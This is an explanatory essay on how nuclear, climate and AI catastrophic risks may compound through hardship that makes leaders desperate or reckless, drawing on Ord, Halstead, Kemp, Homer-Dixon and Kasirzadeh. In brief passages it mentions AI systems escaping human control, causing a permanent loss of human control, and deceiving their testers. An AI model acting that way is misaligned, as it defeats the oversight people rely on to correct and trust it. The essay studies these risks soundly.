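# How nuclear, climate and AI dangers may compound through desperate or reckless leaders

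## What it means for catastrophic risks to compound

Nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) each have their own experts, institutions and literature. Some researchers argue that the three are more dangerous together than apart, and one version of their argument focuses on political leaders. In this version, a danger causes hardship or fear, which leads to conflict, migration or political upheaval. Upheaval changes who holds power or what existing leaders will risk. Leaders' decisions then change the chance of a catastrophe, whether from the original danger or another.

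A run of failed harvests raises food prices, and governments restrict exports to protect their own consumers. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), a review of how an interconnected world produces disasters, points out that such restrictions usually push prices up further. Political decisions have then already made the shock worse. Protests might follow in a country that imports its grain, families might leave, and an election might go to a party promising to confront the neighbouring state. If both countries have nuclear weapons, the failed harvests have raised the chance of nuclear war, and most of the dispute is about how much.

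In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the threat of economic stagnation or environmental collapse could cause discord or panic even if neither happened. The reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* reproduce the passage.

Any of the links can fail. If each of the four steps had an even chance of following from the one before (a figure invented for illustration), one danger in sixteen would get through all four. Fear can also lead leaders to reduce the danger. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a direct line between their governments because slow messages had nearly made them lose control of events. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) recall in *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on worst-case warming, that the idea of "nuclear winter", a collapse in temperatures after a nuclear war, spurred disarmament efforts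 in the 1980s. The argument therefore needs evidence that pressure makes leaders more dangerous on balance, not just examples of frightened leaders behaving badly.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but researchers disagree about how large that share must be. Arnscheidt and colleagues use 10% as an anchor, not a strict rule. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and call the risk of losing 10% or more "decimation risk". They concede that both numbers are partly arbitrary. A 10% loss has a precedent in the Black Death, which killed roughly that share of the world's people, while a 25% loss would be unprecedented. With about eight billion people alive, the two thresholds differ by more than a billion deaths.

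The threshold for a global catastrophe matters when two disasters occur together. Suppose a famine and a war would each kill 6% of humanity. Under the 10% definition, neither is a global catastrophe, but together they are, even if the famine has no effect on the war. Passing the threshold this way only requires adding the deaths, so it isn't enough to show that the two disasters compound.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) follows Ord in defining an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the obvious case, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two others, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control. The death toll alone is therefore an inadequate measure of existential severity. Survivors might rebuild after a war that killed a third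 of humanity, while people might permanently lose control of their future without any mass killing.

A hazard is the event or process that directly causes harm, such as a nuclear exchange or a drought. Vulnerability is whatever in a society determines how much harm the hazard does. A drought that is only an expense for a country with grain reserves and a working government can cause famine in a country with neither. Arnscheidt and colleagues criticize early work for treating risk as nearly the same as hazard, and they expect the worst harm from climate change to come indirectly, through conflict, famine and displacement.

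Kemp and colleagues add exposure (who and what is in the hazard's path) and response. In a climate disaster, leaders matter mainly through how they respond, whether by rationing, exporting, closing borders or going to war. In a nuclear war, a leader's order sets off the hazard itself. The argument about leadership therefore covers both the power to handle a disaster badly and the power to start one.

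### Four kinds of interaction

Two risks compound when they are more likely or more harmful together than they would be apart. Likelihood and harm can come apart, and a little notation helps. If dangers A and B have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both occur in a given period is

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) = \Pr(A) \times \Pr(B).$$

The likelihood of two risks compounds when the chance of both happening is higher than the product of their separate chances. Their harm compounds when both together cause more damage than the sum of what each would cause alone.

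One danger can trigger another. Kemp and colleagues raise the possibility of "warm wars", in which great powers fight over climate damage, shrinking carbon budgets or experiments in solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). In that case, limiting warming would also make war less likely.

One danger can also weaken the response to another. A warmer world with poorer harvests might be no more likely to suffer a nuclear war, but the survivors of one would find it harder to feed themselves and rebuild, so more people would die. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, meaning one that is dormant in normal times and becomes active after some other disaster.

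Two dangers can share a cause. Rivalry between great powers, for example, gives governments a reason to keep nuclear arsenals and to hurry the development of AI. Both risks can then rise at the same time, even if neither affects the other.

Two dangers can also strike together by chance. A large volcanic eruption might darken the sky in a decade when heat had already cut harvests. Since warming did not cause the eruption, the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. Ord observed in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#72*; Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that two independent events, each with a one in 100 chance, have a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding. Such a coincidence is rare, but the harm could still compound if it happened.

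Triggering and shared causes are easy to confuse because both make dangers rise and fall together in the historical record, but they call for different remedies. If warming triggers wars, cutting emissions prevents some of them. If bad government causes both high emissions and wars, cheap clean energy would cut emissions but might not reduce the number of wars. The argument about leaders includes both patterns. Hardship that brings a dangerous leader to power is a trigger. Once in office, that leader might abandon an arms treaty, a climate agreement and the rules on AI within a year, and would then be a shared cause of all three risks.

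### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord's name for a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other sources is an existential risk factor. The factor may or may not be able to cause such a catastrophe by itself. His way of measuring one, as he explained it to Wiblin and colleagues, begins with an imaginary button. Suppose that pressing it guaranteed that the great powers would not fight each other for the next hundred years. How much lower would the total risk be? The answer is the contribution of great-power war, including the arms races and the failures of cooperation that the prospect of war brings with it. In symbols, the contribution of a factor F is

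$$\Pr(X \mid f = f_{\text{sq}}) - \Pr(X \mid f = f_{\min}).$$

X is an existential catastrophe within the chosen period, usually a century. Pr stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". The small f is the level of the factor F. The label "sq" stands for status quo, so f<sub>sq</sub> is the level at which the factor now stands, and f<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level it could take. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% with international tension as it is and 9% with tension at its minimum, tension would contribute one percentage point. (These figures are invented; Ord's own guess for great-power war is slightly more than one point.)

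Decades without a great war may also be decades with careful leaders, who may lower other risks as well. Simply comparing peaceful decades with violent ones would therefore credit peace with some of what the leaders achieved. Pressing the button in the thought experiment avoids this error because it changes one factor and lets only the consequences of that change follow. Historians can't run such an experiment, so estimates of this kind rely heavily on judgement.

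Ord stresses that the contributions of individual factors need not add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe that requires both a great-power war and an AI system rushed into military use. Preventing either the war or the rush would remove the whole 4%, so each factor contributes four percentage points. Together the contributions add up to eight points, twice the actual risk. This double counting makes it harder to divide total risk among factors, but it is also a sign that the two factors cause harm jointly.

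The formula is harder to apply to leadership than to war, because leadership has no natural minimum comparable to the absence of war. Somebody always governs, and the leader who is most cautious about using force might also be timid about cutting emissions. Any estimate of how much bad leadership adds to total risk therefore depends on which better leadership it is compared with.

### Desperate and reckless leaders

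Leaders can be dangerous because they are desperate or because they are reckless. A desperate leader gambles because the situation makes every safe option look like a loss. A reckless leader is disposed, by character or by the nature of the regime, to accept dangers that most others in the same position would refuse.

Hardship can make a sitting leader desperate enough to take risks she would otherwise avoid, or it can bring a reckless leader to power. Suppose a president whose country is running short of food faces defeat at the next election and probably prison after it. In desperation, she might start a border war that she would have avoided in a better year, in the hope that victory will save her. Alternatively, the shortage might cost her the election and put in office a reckless successor who has spent his career calling for that war and would have started it even if food had been plentiful.

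An observer who saw only the war could not tell whether desperation or recklessness led to it, and different evidence bears on each explanation. To test for desperation, researchers can compare how the same leaders, or similar ones, act in good times and bad, and check whether they take larger risks when they are losing. To test for recklessness, they can compare different leaders under similar pressure and examine how each came to power. Researchers can't use a finding that hungry or frightened voters prefer hardliners to determine whether pressure makes a moderate leader gamble, or use laboratory evidence that people take risks to avoid losses to determine whom voters choose.

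The remedies also differ. A desperate leader may stop if someone offers a tolerable way out, and added threats can backfire by making the safe options look even worse. A reckless leader may accept the concession and carry on, so protection has to come from a legislature, a court or a general able to refuse. Real cases mix the two. A reckless leader who starts a war and begins to lose it has every reason to become desperate. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a similar mixture in explaining why anyone creates global hazards. They argue that a few actors pursue power and profit at everyone else's expense, and that these actors work within systems that make the risk look sensible.

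### Where the three dangers stand in late 2026

Warming is close to 1.5°C, the lower target that governments set in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation (2026) puts the 2024 average at 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, but cautions that one year above 1.5°C is not yet a lasting breach. Kemp and colleagues (2022) collected projections of warming by the end of the century, which ranged from 2.1°C to 3.9°C on the trajectory at the time, with a central estimate of 2.1°C if governments met all their long-term pledges. Those figures are four years old, so they are only a rough guide. The upper part of the range is above 3°C, the level at which Kemp and colleagues start to call climate change extreme.

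Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own most of the warheads. New START, the last treaty to cap those two arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the ones ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty expired in February 2026, which removed the legal limit. Either government can now deploy more than that by moving weapons from storage onto missiles.

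AI changes fastest of the three, and any account of what the best systems can do is out of date within months. The leading systems write and run software and complete long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, under commercial and geopolitical pressure. The Global Challenges Foundation says an arms race in autonomous weapons is already under way. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before any system matches people in every area, by destabilising economies and societies or by adding to biological and nuclear dangers.

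## The case that the risks form one system

People who hold this view think that listing catastrophic risks separately misdescribes the danger. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that "we face global catastrophic risk – not risks", and treat nuclear weapons, warming and AI as contributors to a single total risk. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues write in *Global polycrisis* (2024) that entangled crises "must be addressed as a whole; they cannot be resolved individually".

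Lawrence and colleagues argue that crises such as wars, price shocks and epidemics arrive together because trade, finance, energy, food and communications now join most of humanity into a few worldwide systems, and trouble in one system spreads to the others. They object to the phrase "perfect storm", which politicians often use for such a run of crises, because it implies bad luck. If they are right, multiplying the separate chances of two disasters will usually underestimate the chance of both.

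### Three trends behind simultaneous crises

*Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the most detailed account of why crises should coincide, traces the pattern to three long-term trends.

- The human economy has become very large compared with the natural systems that supply it. By their figures, world output has grown nearly twentyfold since the 1950s, and the resources people take from nature and the waste they return have grown about sevenfold.
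- The connections that carry goods, energy and information have become denser and faster.
- Institutions, technologies and farming methods have become more alike, partly because firms seek economies of scale and cut spare capacity.

The growth of connections and the loss of variety reinforce each other. For example, standard-size shipping containers make trade easier, and more trade gives more ports a reason to adopt the standard.

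Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that these trends put societies under several pressures at once, help failures spread further, and make systems too complicated for managers to understand or control. The trends also make outside help scarcer. When the Soviet Union collapsed, most of the world economy kept working and could provide money, goods and expertise. If a crisis struck every major economy in the same year, few places would be able to do that.

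### How a crisis builds and spreads

Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe three patterns, which usually occur in combination. In a "long fuse big bang", pressure accumulates slowly and then causes a sudden break. The break comes when

$$\frac{\text{stress}}{\text{coping capacity}} > 1,$$

where coping capacity is a society's ability to absorb pressure or adjust to it without disaster.

In the pattern called "simultaneous stresses", two or more pressures act on the same system. Sometimes a crisis requires all of them, as a malaria outbreak requires both the parasite and the mosquito, and sometimes any one would be enough. The difference matters for prevention because removing one pressure stops the crisis only when all of them are required.

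A "ramifying cascade" is a sudden failure at one point in a network that spreads to its neighbours and then to theirs.

The 2008 food crisis involved all three. New farmland was getting scarcer, extra fertiliser and irrigation were yielding less, extreme weather was becoming more common, and a growing and richer population wanted more food, especially meat. High oil prices then raised farmers' costs and encouraged them to grow fuel crops. Grain stocks were already low when a long drought hit Australia. Brazil, India and Vietnam were among the countries that banned some food exports, which drove prices up further. Many importing governments had run down their reserves because they trusted world markets to supply them. The average price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries.

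Major wheat and maize exporters raised production by 25% to 30% the following year because high prices made it profitable, so the markets that had spread the shortage also helped to end it. But in 2010 Russia banned grain exports after a severe drought, and world food prices passed their 2008 level. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think expensive food probably helped trigger the uprisings that began in Tunisia that December. If so, Russia's failed harvest contributed to political upheaval in other countries.

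Their other case is the financial crash. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 in June, and American petrol passed $4 a gallon. Many families in distant new suburbs had weak finances and long drives to work, so more of them defaulted on their mortgages, and securities backed by those mortgages lost value. In their account, the oil shock helped to set off a banking crisis that easy credit and poor regulation had made possible. This explanation is less settled than the one about food, and Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crash.

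A critic might point out that societies have often come out of crises better organised and more inventive. They accept this, but describe this century as a race between problems that are getting harder and our growing ability to solve them. In 2015 they were unwilling to say which would win.

### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

Homer-Dixon also helped turn "polycrisis", a fashionable word after the 2023 World Economic Forum in Davos, into a model. Lawrence and colleagues use the word for crises in several global systems that cause or worsen one another and together seriously damage humanity's prospects.

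Lawrence and colleagues begin by picturing a single system as a ball in a bowl. Small knocks move the ball, but it rolls back. A stress is a slow change, such as rising debt or a warming climate, that makes the bowl shallower. A trigger is a fast event, such as an uprising or a large bankruptcy, that knocks the ball over the rim. The crisis is the period when the ball is out of the bowl and people are being hurt. It ends when the ball rolls back or settles in another bowl, which may be worse. They say widespread poverty under a repressive government, for example, could be very stable.

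Stresses change slowly, so they are easier to predict than triggers. A government might therefore do better to rebuild grain reserves than to guess which drought or war will test them.

Crises in different systems can become entangled through shared stresses, domino effects in which one crisis sets off the next, or feedbacks in which each makes the other worse. Lawrence and colleagues describe a feedback between economic turmoil, nationalist authoritarianism and declining international cooperation, which they think could tip the world into mass violence. For instance, a slump might help elect a nationalist who then abandons trade agreements and deepens the slump. This feedback is the closest the polycrisis model comes to the argument about dangerous leaders.

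Lawrence and colleagues believe a polycrisis is already under way, made up of the after-effects of COVID-19, unstable food and energy markets, conflict between great powers, political unrest and extreme weather. They say these crises are certainly connected, "although exactly how remains unclear", which is a large gap because their theory is about those connections.

Another difficulty is that they, like Homer-Dixon and colleagues, count an event as a crisis only if it harms large numbers of people, so the Cuban Missile Crisis doesn't qualify. This definition makes crises easier to identify and measure, but it leaves out the near misses that supply much of the evidence about how leaders behave when nuclear war is close.

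### Why connection stops small failures and spreads large ones

Arnscheidt and colleagues apply this thinking to disasters that could kill a tenth of humanity. They divide the sources of risk into hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk, and argue that human societies generate much of all four.

People built nuclear arsenals, burned the fuels that warm the planet and are developing AI, so these hazards come from human activity, unlike an asteroid. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that such hazards persist because of a mismatch of scale, in which a practice that benefits a company or a state tends to survive even if it endangers everyone. The beneficiaries then protect the practice, as fossil fuel companies did by spreading disinformation about climate change for decades.

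Amplification occurs when damage grows beyond a hazard's direct effect. When the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, the blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. On a far larger scale, a nuclear winter could starve people in countries that no missile had hit.

They argue that vulnerability has risen because the world is more connected, less varied and more dependent on technologies that no single person fully understands. They illustrate the effect of connection with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall because its neighbours hold it up, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

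Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 loose ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year, independently of the rest. On average one ladder falls each year, and the chance that all 100 fall is effectively zero. Now suppose that, once tied together, the whole set has a 0.1% chance of falling each year. The rope reduces the average to a tenth of a fall a year, but it raises the chance of losing every ladder from almost nothing to one in a thousand.

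Trade in food similarly lets a country with a poor harvest buy grain from countries with good ones, which prevents many local famines. This fails when several large producers have bad years together and every importer wants the same grain. Warming makes that more likely. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four regions that grow 87% of the world's maize, in which the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rose from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

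The risks of connection don't mean that countries should stop trading. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connection and standardisation have brought large benefits, and they recommend backups and a wider variety of possible responses. Whether connection is worth the risk depends on how often a shock strong enough to bring down the whole system occurs, and the record of modern globalisation is too short to show that.

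If governments started solar geoengineering and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly, so a war that interrupted the work could also bring a climate disaster. Survivors of a collapse could salvage metal from ruined cities, but they might struggle to rebuild industry because earlier generations had burned the easily reached coal and oil.

There is less evidence for this argument when it is applied to the largest dangers than when it is applied to food and finance. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that most research on how global systems generate risk concerns smaller catastrophes and includes little about nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced AI. Applying its lessons to those hazards relies heavily on analogy.

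### Climate change as a link between catastrophes

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for thinking that climate change could become a global catastrophe. It has contributed to the collapse or transformation of many past societies and to all five great mass extinctions. It could directly trigger other disasters, such as international conflict or the spread of disease. It could add to many smaller pressures, including lost land, water shortages and economic damage, until they merged into a synchronous failure. Finally, a warmer world would pose a latent risk to the survivors of a nuclear war.

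Every reason except the historical record concerns what warming would do in combination with something else. Kemp and colleagues caution against drawing simple lessons from the history of premodern societies, which lacked today's ability to move food around the world. They also call the relationship between climate and conflict complicated.

Kemp and colleagues propose an "integrated catastrophe assessment" to study how climate change, conflict, disease and other dangers combine. Researchers would gather findings on each danger, ask experts how it affects the others, and map the connections. They could also adapt existing models of complex systems, such as those economists built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and run them on a standard set of catastrophic scenarios. They might simulate several failed harvests, for example, to see where food shortages would become critical or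 governments would ban exports. Kemp and colleagues expect only rough probabilities from this work.

As a first step, Kemp and colleagues mapped the areas where the average annual temperature would exceed 29°C around 2070. About 30 million people now live in such heat, on 0.8% of the Earth's land. Under fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion would by 2070. The map also shows the capitals of the nuclear-armed states, the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and each country's score on the 2021 Fragile States Index, a measure of political instability. Kemp and colleagues find a "striking overlap" between fragile states and future heat.

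The map is useful for deciding where to look because it identifies countries that may face extreme heat with weak governments. It is reasonable to worry about those that also have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed neighbours. But the overlap is not evidence that heat weakens governments. Many poor and unstable countries are already hot, so some overlap would appear even if heat had no effect on politics.

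The layers also combine fragility scores from 2021 with heat projected for about 2070, and a state can recover or collapse in half a century. The scenarios assume 2.8°C to 3.2°C of warming by about 2070, well above the central estimate even for 2100 if governments keep all their long-term pledges. A dot on a capital doesn't show how well a government guards its warheads or how its leaders would act during a famine. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the fragility scores and the dots are rough proxies.

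### AI damage that accumulates

Discussions of AI catastrophe often concern a sudden event in which a system far more capable than people escapes their control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" kind and contrasts it with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions over the years until another shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. These smaller harms would act like the slow stresses in the polycrisis model.

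Her example is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world has split into rival economic blocs. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars as states and armed groups attack out of "desperation or opportunism". The desperate decisions come late, after years of damage have removed the safer choices.

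The story is a thought experiment and does not show how likely such a sequence is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that no earlier civilisation was so interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread around the world within weeks, but weaker evidence for a permanent collapse, because trade and production recovered.

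### Whether the claim can be tested

A theory that everything is connected predicts nothing, because it fits every outcome. After any disaster, someone can link one crisis to another and count the link as confirmation.

Lawrence and colleagues reply that many crises have no significant link to one another, that two separate polycrises could occur at the same time, and that the word "polycrisis" shouldn't cover every problem in the world. The claim that crises are linked can therefore be wrong in a particular case. For example, someone who says that the oil shock worsened the mortgage crisis has to show that defaults rose more where people drove further to work. Homer-Dixon and colleagues cite evidence of roughly that kind on house prices and foreclosures.

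They also suggest a broader test, in which researchers could use a fixed definition to list the crises of the past century and check whether their frequency, type and severity have changed. If recent crises were no more global, and no more likely to spread from one system to another, than those of the 1920s or 1970s, that would count strongly against the theory. The two cases from 2008 can't settle this, because Homer-Dixon and colleagues chose them to illustrate the theory and both come from the same year. A fair test would include years when pressures were high but no crisis followed.

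It would also need separate measures of stress and coping capacity, as they recognise. Otherwise, an analyst could conclude that a society was overloaded because it collapsed, and then explain the collapse by the overload, which is circular.

Kasirzadeh responds to a related complaint, that her account is too complex to be useful. She argues that its complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to the thresholds that regulators should monitor. But she leaves others to set those thresholds, and monitoring is of little use without them. Arnscheidt and colleagues are more modest about prediction. They think nobody can know the full state of the global system, and they expect abrupt surprises. They also note that warning signs of sudden shifts have often worked better in hindsight than in advance. These limits are a reason to keep reserves and backups, but they give much less support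 to a forecast that warming will lead to nuclear war by a particular route.

### Systems and responsible people

Another complaint is that blaming "the global system" for emissions or arsenals hides who is responsible for them and who profits from them. Lawrence and colleagues report that some critics say the polycrisis idea hides the capitalist interests behind the world's troubles. The researchers reply that such disputes distract from the shared aim of understanding the crises, and that a strict definition makes it harder for powerful people to declare a crisis whenever it suits them. They also blame market deregulation policies for making economies more uniform and more tightly connected, but that doesn't identify the people who chose those policies.

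Arnscheidt and colleagues cite a finding that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. The economy rewards these producers for selling fossil fuels, and billions of people with limited alternatives buy the energy. Describing these incentives doesn't excuse the producers, and Arnscheidt and colleagues want democratic control over those who create global hazards. They concede, however, that a focus on systems can obscure human agency, and say that the subject needs much more work.

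The concession matters most for nuclear weapons, where a handful of people could make the fatal decision, but it also matters for food. In 2008 high food prices put pressure on governments around the world, yet only some banned exports. The pressure helps explain why a ban was tempting, but not why some governments imposed one and others didn't.

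## The case for studying each risk on its own

Researchers who prefer to study nuclear war, climate change and AI separately mostly accept that each can make the others worse. Unlike supporters of the systems view, though, they think these interactions are small next to the direct dangers, and that the largest gains come from learning exactly how a missile launch, a hotter climate or an AI system causes harm. Toby Ord, who devised a way to measure risk factors, thinks AI is by far the most dangerous of the three.

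### Ord's estimates and their revision

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human aims, and at 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He rounded most of his figures to the nearest factor of ten and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), a researcher who posts as MichaelA thought even that margin might be too narrow, because the order of magnitude is itself uncertain on questions like these.

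Ord rated the existential risk from nuclear war low partly because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to kill everyone. In 2022 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of a thermonuclear war by 2070 at 8%, a figure the climate researcher John Halstead quotes in *Climate Change and Longtermism: New Book-Length Report* (2022). A nuclear war could therefore be fairly likely, and kill hundreds of millions of people, while adding little to Ord's estimate of total existential risk.

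In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk he gave four years after *The Precipice*, Ord said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for AI was mixed. He gave no new estimates because he thought none had changed very much.

On climate, Ord pointed out that the world was clearly not following the highest of the four standard emissions scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions rest, but was heading for somewhere between the two lowest. Scientists had also learned more about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C and thinks a value below 5°C is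 95% likely. Much of the existential risk came from the hottest outcomes, so Ord counted both changes as good news. However, the IPCC has become more worried about the harm done by each degree of warming, and its recent reports place serious damage at lower temperatures than its 2014 assessment did.

Nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of New START and a collapse in arms control funding. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that had supplied about 45% of the field's money, had withdrawn. Ord thought arsenals would probably grow, which would weaken one of his reasons for rating the risk from nuclear war as low.

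Ord weighed several changes in judging the risk from AI. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned to play games and tried to beat any opponent. Language models don't have to pursue goals, and they learn a great deal about human values from their training text. This is less reassuring now that companies have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks. Ord also worried about the race between the largest technology companies, and welcomed governments' sudden interest.

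Most of these nuclear and AI developments are political, so studying a danger directly can still include politics. Ord asks how a particular war or race affects a particular danger, without first needing a theory of the whole system.

### Why long chains lose force

The *Climate change problem profile* from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours prompted a long online argument about indirect risk. One commenter expected long causal chains to have weak effects, partly because any link can fail and partly because a longer chain leaves more room for parallel effects that counteract the expected result.

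Drought might bring a strongman to power, but the economists Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that years of poor rain led to more open political competition and tighter limits on rulers. Anyone who considers only how drought could lead to dictatorship will overestimate the danger.

But the argument is strongest when hardship can lead to war by only one route. If it can do so through food prices, refugees, elections and coups, the risks from each route add up, and researchers have to estimate them together.

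### Halstead's estimate of the indirect route

Halstead made the fullest attempt to do this for climate change. His report, *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), is more than 400 pages long and began as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Nineteen experts vetted the report, according to the *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* (2025), whose author accepts the report's conclusions.

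Halstead thought 2.7°C was the most likely level of warming under the policies of 2022, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. In models that add up damage sector by sector, 4°C would cost about 5% of world output, but average incomes would still rise by several hundred per cent by 2100. Halstead also built several models of direct extinction from warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. He concluded that if climate change threatens humanity's future, it must do so indirectly, and that the main candidate is a war between great powers.

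Halstead considers four ways in which warming might lead to such a war: disputes over water, economic losses, civil conflict and migration. He finds little support for the first two. States that share rivers have cooperated far more than they have fought, and the most severe wars between 1495 and 1975 came during economic upswings. Civil conflict is a more plausible cause. One study he cites found that a civil war in one of two countries raised the chance of a military dispute between them by 50% to 80%, although most such disputes stop short of war.

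Halstead is more doubtful that warming causes civil wars. A well-known 2009 study by Marshall Burke and colleagues predicted that warming would increase civil war in Africa by about 50% by 2030, even with strong economic growth and more democracy. Between 2002 and 2008, the number of large civil wars there fell by about half while temperatures rose. Six years can't refute a forecast for 2030, but the number of wars moved so far in the opposite direction that he gives the study little weight.

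He then considers the rivalries that could produce a great-power war. The United States and China might fight over Taiwan or over which of them leads the world, and he can't see how warming would matter much to either dispute. He takes the same view of the United States and Russia. He thinks warming is most likely to contribute to a war between India and Pakistan, because both countries are hot, about 40% of their workers farm, and they have fought repeatedly over Kashmir. Even there, he expects other causes to matter more.

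That judgement depends heavily on the choice of economic model. In the two sector-by-sector studies Halstead uses, 4°C of warming leaves the average Indian in 2100 between 8% and 15% poorer than without climate change. A third study, which infers the damage from how economies responded to past weather, puts the loss at 80%. Halstead prefers the lower figures, though he says they could be too small by a factor of two to four.

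Halstead puts the chance that climate change leads to a great-power war and then to an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000. His pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000. To reach it, he assumes that warming accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict accounts for a fifth of the risk of war between them. By that route, warming would account for about one-fifteenth of the risk of an India–Pakistan war. He also assumes that conflict between the two countries accounts for only 10% of the AI risk from great-power war, because most advanced AI work happens in the United States and China.

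Halstead says climate change clearly makes war between states more likely on balance, but calls it "a relatively weak lever". He also admits that almost no research exists on many of the quantities in his model. His and Ord's low figures don't independently confirm each other, because Ord based his climate estimate partly on unpublished work by Halstead, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022).

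### Whether he underrates social breakdown

Critics reply that Halstead tests each pressure against a society that is otherwise functioning. In the 80,000 Hours discussion, one commenter accepted that farming could probably cope with the warming now expected, but asked whether it could do so while supply chains, finance and relations between states were also in crisis. Sector-by-sector models can't answer this well, because researchers build them from evidence about fairly normal conditions. Kemp and colleagues make a similar complaint about climate research in general.

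Another objection, made by Halstead, is that the greater direct dangers should, as a rule, also have the greater indirect effects. For example, if biotechnology put weapons of mass destruction within many people's reach, the effects on trade and politics would be enormous. 80,000 Hours similarly reasoned that if climate change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction by itself, its contribution to other risks was probably at most ten times that. A commenter called jackva replied that nothing justifies a fixed ratio between direct and indirect risk. Great-power war supports jackva's point, since Halstead says it would not cause a global catastrophe on its own but cites estimates that it adds a percentage point or more to existential risk.

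The model also assumes that all the danger comes through India's conflicts with Pakistan and China, so it leaves out the possibility that food prices or migration help a reckless leader win power in Washington, Moscow or a European capital. Halstead would probably answer that warming has a small effect on rich economies. But voters can react strongly to a modest rise in migration or prices, and his model doesn't estimate the size of that reaction.

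Defenders of the low estimate can reasonably reply that almost anything that harms a society could count as a risk factor for war. One participant in the 80,000 Hours discussion listed the underpricing of water, Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser and Indian nationalism. Critics have to show that climate change is much more important than these other factors. So far they have given good reasons to distrust a figure as low as 1 in 100,000, but those reasons aren't evidence for one as high as 1 in 100.

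### Different dangers need different experts

Even people who accept a large indirect effect might still work on the direct danger. An engineer who knows how missile-warning systems fail can help give a president more time to check an alarm, but that knowledge is of little use for cutting emissions from cement or finding out whether an AI system deceives its testers. Halstead recommends that people who fear a great-power war work on its recognised causes, such as disputed territories, arms races and the handling of shifts in power. Cutting emissions would be a very roundabout way to reduce the risk of such a war.

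80,000 Hours argues that someone who fears that warming will make a pandemic more likely should usually work on preventing pandemics. It makes an exception for problems that may share a cause. If many parts of a company are failing for seemingly different reasons, for example, the company's culture may be to blame, and fixing that could be more efficient than fixing each part in turn. 80,000 Hours doesn't think climate change is like this, but dangerous leadership might be, since one leader could raise all three risks.

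Jackva points out that the case for direct work rests on an unstated assumption that the work will succeed. The safety of AI could conceivably depend entirely on relations between states in 2035, in which case technical research would achieve nothing. He offers this as an extreme example. In a milder case, engineers might design a sound safety test that a government in a hurry decides to skip.

### Counting the same danger twice

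Suppose software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president orders a retaliatory strike. Nuclear specialists could count the disaster as a nuclear war, AI specialists as an AI failure, and students of great-power rivalry as a result of international tension. Adding their estimates would then overstate the total risk, as adding Ord's overlapping risk factors does. Ord's estimates are the best known, but MichaelA found it unclear whether his 1 in 10 for AI includes systems that destabilise nuclear strategy.

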